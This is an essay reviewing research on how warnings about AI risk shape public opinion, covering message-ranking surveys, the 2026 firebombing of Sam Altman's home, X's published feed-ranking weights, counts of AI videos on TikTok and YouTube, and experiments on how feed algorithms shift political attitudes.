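*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI people find most compelling. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people in the United States. Participants saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health. Existential risk ranked last overall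 but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages, because participants can't call everything compelling. But some theme had to come first and another last, whether all 18 messages would have persuaded people to sign a petition or none would have. Participants also didn't estimate any risk before or after seeing the messages, so the ranking cannot show that messages about jobs change beliefs more than messages about extinction. A single message can also distort a theme's rank. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, participants picked the theme as best about as often as worst.

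Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, offer three explanations for why extinction ranked low. They suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. The first explanation fits poorly with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which participants' beliefs moved slightly towards the extinction headlines. The third seems more plausible to me, since a person can find extinction believable and still care more about whether their daughter will find work.

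The wording of a text about AI may matter less than its subject. Many critics worry that describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", misleads the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version with human-like wording, and half read the same content without it. For instance, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions, and on the other it was inconclusive.

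Hou and colleagues gave 97 of their 815 participants a different set of readings, a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic AI risks, to check that one reading session could change anybody's mind. They report the results as Bayes factors, which here show how many times more likely the data are if people changed their beliefs than if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 for a gloomier view of AI's effect on society, and 37 for less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence favoured little or no change in beliefs about whether AI would replace human workers. It was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the belief closest to existential risk. That may be because the group was small and the questions about control differed before and after the reading. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, a weakness this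 part of the study shares with the Harvard survey.

### Demand effects and fading

People who take part in a study often guess what it is about and give the answer the researcher seems to want, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is a particular risk when a survey asks for the probability of extinction, shows a video about extinction and then asks for the probability again. Nearly all participants will see the point, and they can raise their number without any consequence. At Harvard, the audience rated the speaker's argument while the speaker was in the room, though the survey was anonymous.

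People's tendency to give the answers they think researchers want probably doesn't explain all of these results. Readers of the Doomsday packet became gloomier about society and safety testing but not about jobs, whereas people who were only trying to please the researchers might have given gloomier answers throughout. In the AI Impacts poll, a fair number of people lowered their risk estimates after reading an argument that AI is dangerous. A randomly assigned control group helps only if its members also read something and can't easily tell which answer the researchers hope for. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, so their experiments don't fully rule out this effect. Researchers can also hide the connection between message and question by leaving several days between them, as Hovland and Weiss did at Yale.

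Measuring beliefs after a delay would also show how much the effects fade. All the studies here measured beliefs within minutes or hours of the warning. The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its participants, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that holds for its own surveys, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4. The advantage of a credible speaker also faded by about half in the studies that Kumkale and colleagues combined, though most of those studies were about other subjects.

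People outside a study may hear similar warnings every week, and repetition could offset the fading of each warning's effect. Repeated warnings could also tire people, or mostly reach those who already agree. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls barely changed over three years of warnings, so either their lasting effect was small, or reassurances and everyday experience with chatbots cancelled it out.

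The samples are another source of uncertainty. The Observatory, Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A commenter on the Observatory's results said that Prolific users are unusually educated and liberal, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If liberals are now more willing than conservatives to accept warnings about AI, the Observatory's figures may overstate the effect on Americans as a whole. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology.

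### From belief to action

Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of extinction from 13% to 20% may do nothing about it. In The Argument's poll, most of the voters who expected extinction did not rank AI as a top issue. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at one form of behaviour, what people type into search engines. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

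Even the most compelling message may not lead to political action. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A campaign that chose its message from the ranking alone could worry many people who then sign up for a course instead of contacting their representative.

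A better test would randomly assign people to see a warning and then measure what they do, such as signing a real petition or writing to a politician. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Some critics fear that alarming talk will lead a few people to do something terrible. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texas man of the attack, and of then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it down and kill anyone inside. They say he was carrying a document called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California,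 *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The document also discussed "our impending extinction" (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, *If I am going to advocate for others to kill*, 2026).

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, blamed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing "This is the logical outcome," according to the NonZero Newsletter. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, argued that apocalyptic framing had become "dangerous in itself" because unstable people may hear it as a call to arms. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument that drew a comparison to Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who said the disaster he expected from technology justified his almost twenty years of bombings.

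The known facts give this charge some support. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), which condemns the attack, confirms that the suspect joined the group's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group said that none explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". KRDO reported that he also talked to podcast hosts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

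Other facts complicate the case. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). He has pleaded not guilty, and in July 2026 the case had not reached its preliminary hearing. Police were also looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Someone fired a gun at Altman's home within three days of the first attack, but the authorities attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*).

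If the allegations are true, the attacker gave fear of extinction as his reason. It is much harder to know whether he would have attacked anyone if he had never heard of AI risk, because a person in a psychotic state might have fixed on another threat and another target. The attack is evidence that extinction talk drives some people to violence, since such attacks are more likely if it does. But it is a single case, and tens of millions of Americans think extinction from AI is likely.

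Experiments cannot settle whether warnings about AI lead to violence, because the effect could be too rare for any survey to detect and still put people in serious danger. Suppose warnings made one listener in ten million violent. The expected number of attackers among Hoes and Gilardi's 10,800 participants would be about 0.001, but a warning that reached a hundred million people would be expected to produce ten.

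If alarming language is to blame, campaigners aren't the only ones responsible. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed this out after he called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". In the same post he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". In Angelo (2026), *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, included his own industry's leaders when he asked for language to be toned down.

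None of this affects whether the warnings are true. If AI could kill everyone, keeping quiet would also put lives at risk, and a speaker who believes it can say so while stating plainly that violence is wrong. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he did not think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community for the attacks. He also said it was time to think about how to keep debates about AI safety from leading people to extremist ideas. Moderators and podcast hosts can start on that without knowing what caused this attack, because they are sometimes the first to hear someone talk about killing executives.

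## How do feeds choose what people see about AI?

The participants in these studies saw a warning about AI because a researcher showed it to them. On X, YouTube and TikTok, software selects the posts, mostly by engagement ranking. This ranking predicts which posts a user will click, reply to, share or keep watching, and puts those first. A chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

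X is the easiest platform to examine because the company has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, which users see by default.

### From millions of posts to one screen

With a May release of this code, X (2026) described what happens each time someone requests the feed. The software first loads the user's recent likes, replies and shares, along with a list of the accounts they follow. A program named Thunder then supplies recent posts from those accounts as candidates, and a machine-learning system named Phoenix searches for more among everyone else's posts. Phoenix converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Someone who has replied to several posts about AI and jobs may therefore start to see posts about AI from accounts they don't follow.

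Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from people they have blocked or containing words they have muted. For each post that is left, Phoenix estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software combines these estimates into one number:

score = sum of (weight × probability) over all the actions

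Actions with high weights count more toward a post's score. The software lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, then sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A final filter removes spam, deleted posts and violent material. What the user does next goes into the record that the software loads next time, so the feed keeps adjusting to them.

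None of the 15 actions measures whether a post is true. The formula can also fill someone's feed with posts about AI without any rule about AI, as long as that person reacts to such posts.

X published its weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them, including these:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
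| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it elsewhere | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Click "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights in X's code multiply the predicted probabilities that a user will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like. If a user has a 3% chance of liking a post and a 0.003% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.015 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.007. Some readers of the code concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes, and the next day X's developers added a note to correct this.

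This also makes it harder for a group to bury a post it dislikes. According to Antipov, a negative reaction affects the ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, so mass reports from people who opened it through a link in a group chat should have little effect. The code can help accounts with few followers by lifting a post less than a day old to around 15th place in a stranger's feed. An unknown person with something striking to say about AI therefore has some chance of reaching people beyond their followers.

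### A measured post and an alarming one

The formula can favour alarm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a share 5 and a reply 10. (X's August weights also made a reply worth ten likes.) Two posts about AI are candidates for the same place in one user's feed.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
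| Alarming | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The measured post scores 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06, and the alarming one scores 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.17. The alarming post scores almost three times as high, although the user is less likely to like it. Most of the difference comes from replies, and a reply that calls the post nonsense counts as much as one that thanks the author. A reassuring post can score high in the same way. If somebody provokes a long argument by mocking everyone who fears AI, their post will outscore a patient explanation of why the risk may be small.

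The example leaves out the negative weights, which can reverse the result. In X's August figures, clicking "not interested" counted against a post about 86 times as much as a like counted for it. With that weight added to the example, the alarming post loses its lead if the user is 0.13 percentage points more likely to click "not interested" on it than on the measured post, or 13 extra clicks for every 10,000 showings. Whether an alarming post ranks higher depends on how people react to it. The software predicts this separately for each user, so the same post about superintelligence might top one person's feed and never appear in another's.

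### What outsiders cannot check

*Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, criticized X's earlier release, in January 2026, for omitting the weights and the training data. The August release included the weights, but *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists many other omissions, including the trained version of Phoenix, the prompts for the AI system that classifies posts, the auction that places advertisements, and several of the cutoffs in X's safety rules. Without the trained model, nobody outside the company can compare the scores it would give two posts about AI.

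TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check whether X runs the code it publishes. Without such a check, users have to trust the company that it does.

Even correct weights soon go out of date. In 2023 a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, if a file described in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* was accurate. By August 2026 it counted as much as five reposts, as X now calls retweets. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of the AI model Claude, reports that after 24 November the weight of a like rose to 0.708 and that of "not interested" moved to −55.72. The penalty for "not interested" became harsher in absolute terms, as Mick says, but shrank relative to a like, from about 86 times as much to about 79. One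 user's reading of a very large body of code could contain mistakes, but the formula almost certainly changes every few weeks. A researcher who studies what X amplified in August may be describing a different feed from the one people had in December.

Outsiders know much less about how YouTube and TikTok rank videos than about how X ranks posts. Both companies rank videos by engagement and predicted relevance, according to *Algorithmic curation, information security, and public trust on social platforms*, a review of research on the two platforms by Akbergen, Aidarbekov and Hwang. YouTube suggests videos on its homepage and in a sidebar next to the current video, and can play the next one automatically. TikTok's For You page is a single stream that adapts quickly to small signals, such as whether someone watches a clip again. X's weights don't show how much a replay counts on TikTok, or how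 much ten extra minutes of viewing counts on YouTube, so researchers mostly have to infer this from what the platforms recommend.

### How creators adapt

Creators can learn what a feed favours from their view counts. If someone's careful video about AI at work gets 2,000 views and their video about AI killing everyone gets 200,000, they have a reason to make more like the second. Creators who ignore such results will tend to have smaller audiences, so the videos most people see could become more dramatic even if no creator changed their style.

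People can learn from X's published weights what the feed rewards. Within days of the August release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gave the main numbers to people who post for a living, with links copied by readers at the top and likes near the bottom. Mick's thread ends with a long list of what "the algorithm likes". When X, then called Twitter, first released code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that people could use the information to game the ranking.

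X seems to be trying to prevent some of this. Mick reports that it now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X's description of the label, predicted replies to these posts do not count towards their ranking. He could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. If the rule is in force, a post that ends "Will AI kill us all? Tell me below!" may lose its points for replies, while a post that asserts that AI will kill us all and starts a furious argument without asking for replies might keep them.

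*YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries* (Padilla, 2026) reviews research on how YouTube shapes the videos people make for it. Creators can lose advertising income if they break the platform's rules, and they share theories about what its software rewards. Earlier studies found that titles often appeal to fear or conflict, and that creators design thumbnails to attract attention. Padilla's own example is a video with 1.6 million views whose title claimed that AI "says why it will kill us all" and that experts agree. People who read only the title would have gotten a badly distorted idea of expert opinion.

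Optimists exaggerate for the same reason. A TikTok video about using AI to look for work includes the claim that "job search just became unfair", which is probably no more accurate. Ranking is only one of the pressures on creators. Some also have sponsors who pay them to cover AI.

### Do feeds favour anger?

Mark Cuban thinks feeds favour hostile posts about AI. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, argues more broadly that X's ranking model learned during training to promote whatever gets a lot of likes, replies and reposts. Insults and disinformation get quick reactions, from outrage as well as agreement, so he says the model has in effect learned that "anger keeps people on the platform". He says this benefits populist and right-wing accounts most, without anyone having to code a preference for them.

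This fits the invented example, in which replies carried the alarming post to the top. But Wiedemann was giving an expert opinion on the January code, not reporting a measurement, and X had not yet published the heavy penalties for posts that people mute, block or report. Angry posts attract more of those reactions too. To find out whether replies or penalties have the larger effect, a researcher would have to compare what the ranked feed showed users with what a chronological feed would have shown the same users at the same moment, and count the angry posts in each. To test Cuban's claim, they would count hostile and friendly posts about AI.

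The audits that Akbergen and colleagues review examined political leaning, misinformation and variety on YouTube and TikTok, but not anger or AI. In the simplest kind of audit, a scripted account watches a fixed set of videos, follows the recommendations, and records where they lead. On YouTube, such audits and studies of real users found mild ideological echo chambers and a small drift to the political right during long sessions of following recommendations. They found little sign that recommendations gradually draw the average user into extreme material.

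A more elaborate design separates the platform's influence from the viewer's. Automated accounts first replay a real person's viewing history. They then follow a simple rule, such as always clicking the top suggestion in the sidebar, while the person keeps choosing for themselves. Comparing the two shows whether the recommendations lead to more extreme videos than the person's own choices do. On average, YouTube's recommendations led to more moderate political viewing. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, and the homepage took longer.

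If the same pattern holds for AI videos as for political ones, someone who watches only predictions of extinction is more likely to have sought them out than to have reached them through recommendations. That assumption is very uncertain, because political videos have been scrutinized for years and YouTube may treat them with special care.

TikTok appears to narrow a user's feed faster once the user has settled on a subject, and the narrowing can be hard to undo. In interviews, users said unwanted videos came back after they had clicked "not interested" or blocked an account. Akbergen and colleagues also give a table of effect sizes, in which, for example, 40 to 50 swipes on one theme raise the share of videos on that theme by 20–30%. These numbers deserve little weight, because the paper doesn't cite the audits behind them and one row lists TikTok as dropping an old interest two to three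 times faster than YouTube, which is hard to reconcile with the interviews.

### What the videos contain

Feeds can only choose from what people post. The largest count of videos about AI comes from Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, an article in a newsletter on technology and politics. It covers about 25,000 videos posted on TikTok and YouTube in 2026, which together had more than two billion views. The researchers searched for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI, transcribed the speech with software, and had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, sort the videos by attitude and topic. They checked samples by hand to decide how confident the models had to be.

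Videos that embrace AI outnumbered videos that oppose it by about 3 to 1. Free Systems calls the two groups "adopters" and "resisters", because many of the videos show someone using AI or refusing to, without offering an opinion. The shares below count each video in proportion to its views.

| Adopting AI | Share | Resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and visual effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
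| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Existential risk makes up 8% of the resisting part, which is itself about a quarter of the total. If the ratio of 3 to 1 holds for views as well as for videos, then only about 2% of views, or very roughly 40 million, were of videos about existential risk. Scientific breakthroughs, AI companies' favourite promise, also make up only a small share, at 1% of the adopting part and less than 1% of the whole.

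The most popular videos about existential risk were often clips of well-known experts or summaries of their views. One shows Geoffrey Hinton under the title "Godfather of AI: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!" After an expert gives an interview, someone else chooses which short clip to post and what to title it. Hinton's reputation then makes the title more credible, even though he may never have seen it. Other videos featured no expert, such as one warning that AI "can be very demonic".

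Three of the resisters' concerns rank in the same order as in YouGov's spring 2026 poll: deepfakes, then jobs, then extinction. Videos may shape people's worries, or creators may make videos about what already worries people, and a count of videos cannot show which.

The ratio of 3 to 1 is limited evidence of what people see, partly because it depends on the search terms. A longer list of enthusiastic keywords would have found more enthusiastic videos, and the count misses any video that uses none of the listed words. Searching for keywords also produces a collection that no user has ever had in their feed. Someone who replays every clip of Hinton will see far more than 2%, and many people will see none.

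Another weakness is that Free Systems doesn't report how often the AI models put a video in the wrong group. These mistakes distort small categories most. If the models had wrongly labelled 3% of the other resisting videos as existential risk, more than a third of the videos in that category wouldn't belong there. Memes are also hard to sort, because the transcript of a video of dancing pandas contains very little to classify.

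A reader who commented on the article doubted that memes belong among the adopters. Someone can use AI to make a silly video and still think that AI is bad for the world, or have no opinion on it. If the ratio applies to views, leaving out the memes cuts it from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. I think the lower figure is a better guide to attitudes, though the higher one may be a fair measure of how much AI-made material people scroll through.

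Another commenter objected that views do not amount to approval. A video with two million views and comments full of complaints about "AI slop" counts as adoption, just like one that everybody enjoyed. The commenter suspected that the ratio reflects what is easy to produce, because AI tools let creators make many more videos than before. View counts also don't show where viewers live, although the article is about Americans, and one person who plays a clip five times may add five views.

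Another count puts views of channels about existential risk at more than 250 million, several times the 40 million implied here. Both figures can be right, because a channel's total may include several years of videos and some on other subjects, whereas Free Systems counted only videos that its keywords found, and only for 2026. The 8% is therefore a share of one particular collection, and tens of millions of views is a lot for any subject, even if entertainment videos get more.

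This study makes Cuban's claim look doubtful, at least for TikTok and YouTube. The claim could still be true, because feeds could be amplifying hostile videos while friendly ones remain more common. For example, if resisters made only a tenth of all videos about AI but got a quarter of the views, the feeds might well be favouring them. Free Systems does not give the figures needed to check this.

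### Explainers and health advice

Padilla began with 60,603 videos from 2023 and 2024 that YouTube returned for "Artificial Intelligence". He kept the 514 in Spanish whose titles asked what artificial intelligence is, then studied the captions of the 31 that had more than 10,000 views.

Six of the 31 videos raised the possibility of a machine uprising, in which AI might seize nuclear weapons and wipe out humanity. Others stressed that even engineers don't understand what AI is learning. Padilla calls such alarmist stories particularly prevalent, which seems a bit strong for six videos, though it is a striking proportion for videos meant to explain a technology to beginners. The same creators were cheerful about work, and expected AI to take over dull tasks and leave people with more interesting ones. Hardly any explained how AI works. Most compared it to a human mind, and only one, from a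 mathematics channel, called it a branch of mathematics. The comparison to a mind may not matter much if the result of the experiment by Hou and colleagues holds, since they found that human-like wording barely changes what people believe about AI.

Padilla did not analyse the 483 videos with fewer views, so his study describes what successful explainers contain but does not show why they succeeded. If machine uprisings came up in one in five popular videos but only one in fifty unpopular ones, that would suggest that alarm helps a video spread, or at least tends to appear alongside something that does.

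*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024 about using language models, the technology behind chatbots, for health. TikTok and YouTube had the most positive tone of the five sources and news articles the least positive, and the overall tone became more positive over the two years. TikTok videos and Reddit posts were the least likely to mention risks. For example, possible damage to relationships between patients and those who care for them came up in 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts.

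YouTube videos were generally positive in tone, but about 76% mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as invented facts, close to the 79% for news. So a positive video may still be fairly balanced. Length probably accounts for part of the difference between platforms, because longer videos have more chances to mention a risk. The typical YouTube video in the study had about 3,200 words and the typical TikTok video about 230, and Zhou and colleagues recorded only whether an item mentioned a risk, not how much it said about it.

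The study also used an AI model to identify the risks, and the model agreed only moderately well with human readers on a sample of 100 items. The TikTok data stop in August 2024 because of a technical fault. People who ask a chatbot about their health have little reason to bring up human extinction, so the study doesn't show how often TikTok users encounter that idea. It does suggest that the same platform can look complacent or alarmist about AI depending on which videos a researcher collects, since an hour of Padilla's explainers would leave a very different impression from an hour of health tips.

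## Does algorithmic ranking change what people believe?

People can see many posts about AI in their feeds without changing their opinions. To test whether ranking changes beliefs, researchers have to alter it for randomly chosen users and compare them with users whose feed stays the same. No published experiment of this kind appears to have measured beliefs about AI risk. The best evidence comes from experiments on politics, and two of the main ones seem at first to contradict each other.

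### Switching X's ranking on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to keep to their assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X had no part in the study. YouGov recruited the participants, who all used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the surveys before and after.

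About 76% had already been using the algorithmic feed, and the other 24% had been using the chronological one. The researchers therefore ran two experiments at once, switching the algorithm on for the chronological users and off for the algorithmic users. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with similar users who stayed on their old feed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

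| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4* | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7* | +0.2 |

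Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative, and switching it off did not move them back. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarization).

The first column is based on at most about 1,200 of the 4,965 people, so its margins of error are wide. The true effect on policy priorities could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The second column is based on about three times as many people, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a reversal of the same size.

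Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. For some participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22% in the chronological feed) and more conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%). People who had switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, which changed their chronological feeds too. Conservative accounts would now supply 9 percentage points more of the posts in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

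The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose someone tries the "For You" feed, keeps seeing an account that predicts superintelligence within two years, and follows it. If they go back to the chronological feed, they will still see its predictions.

Following conservative accounts is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by only half as much as the share without a positive view of Zelensky. Some opinions may outlast the posts that prompted them. The results fit a lasting effect of either kind. After seven weeks, 41% of the people who had switched to the algorithmic feed lacked a positive view of Zelensky, the same share as among those who had used it all along. Among those who stayed on the chronological feed, it was 33%.

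The two groups of users may also react differently to the same posts. Those who had been using the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off, but the researchers could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control, which might lead people to reject the default feed and also affect how they respond to it.

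### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

Three years earlier, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta had run a similar test. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how they moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Yet their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

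*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes two related experiments on Facebook. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other cut what they saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably changed polarization.

These findings conflict with the X experiment less than they seem to. Meta's researchers only switched the algorithm off, and doing so had no detectable effect in the X experiment either. Both experiments measured affective polarization, and neither changed it. The new results from X come from switching the algorithm on. Most of Meta's participants had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so any effect on whom they followed or what they thought could have happened long before the experiment began.

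Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of the company's internal documents, raised this objection when the Meta results came out. She told reporters that by autumn 2020, thousands of users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would have flooded a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). She added that Meta had by then introduced some of its most aggressive measures to protect the election. If so, the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that was under unusually strict safeguards.

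Other explanations could also reconcile the results. Gauthier and colleagues asked about that summer's news, and views on a current investigation are probably easier to change than party loyalty. X and Facebook also have different users, owners and content. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X's algorithm promoted engaging content, which happened to be conservative in that setting. If so, the same algorithm could push people in a different direction in another country or on another subject.

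Meta's involvement is a smaller concern. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, thought the company had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence, but he called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

All of these experiments could miss a large effect because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people on a platform with many millions. Iyer notes that Meta's participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, so the algorithm still affected some of what they saw. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, says that changing a feed algorithm alters how people interact as well as what they see. If X stopped rewarding replies for everyone, creators would write different posts, and no experiment on individual users can show how that would affect public opinion.

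### A YouTube that leans one way

People who worry about YouTube usually fear a "filter bubble", in which the site keeps offering more of the same, or a "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both in four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a copy of YouTube they built (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*).

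In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four real recommendations. For some participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed, while for others, three agreed and one disagreed. Each person watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

The one-sided recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos than conservatives with a balanced choice, and liberals who received them chose 6 points more than liberals with a balanced choice. But their opinions barely moved, with two exceptions in the third experiment, where conservatives ended up 0.03 further to the right on a scale from 0 to 1 and some moderates ended up 0.05 further to the right. The fourth experiment tested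 for a rabbit-hole effect by assigning people to sequences of videos that either did or didn't become steadily more extreme. Overall, Liu and colleagues found only minimal shifts in attitude.

The opening video affected opinions more than the recommendations did. Moderates who started with a liberal video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a conservative one, and some of these differences were at least twice as large as the smallest recommendation effect the experiments could reliably detect. That makes sense, because participants could avoid a recommendation but could not skip the first 30 seconds of the assigned video. It also suggests that the studies in which people had to read a warning about AI may overstate its effect in a feed, where they could scroll past it.

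Liu and colleagues acknowledge that half an hour on a copy of YouTube is weak evidence about the effects of years on the real one, and that a small, vulnerable group could still be affected. They cite a longer study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which researchers nudged the recommendation algorithm towards balanced news. The users watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

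### Moving hostile posts up or down

Some experiments keep algorithmic ranking in place but change which kinds of posts people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feed as it loaded. An AI model scored each political post from zero to eight by counting signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or contempt for the other party. The extension moved every post that scored four or more down the feed for one group and inserted extra posts of this kind for another. Two control groups kept their normal feeds.

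After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were also less angry, and those who saw more were angrier, by about five points out of 100. This difference in mood had disappeared by the final survey.

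Nearly three-quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. This is an advantage over most experiments on AI warnings, in which people can easily guess what the researchers hope to find.

An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought the result helped to explain the earlier failures, since changing how much people see from each political side often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. But the result concerns feelings, which can change without any change in beliefs about the world. A feed full of furious posts about AI companies might make people loathe Sam Altman without changing their estimate of the chance of extinction.

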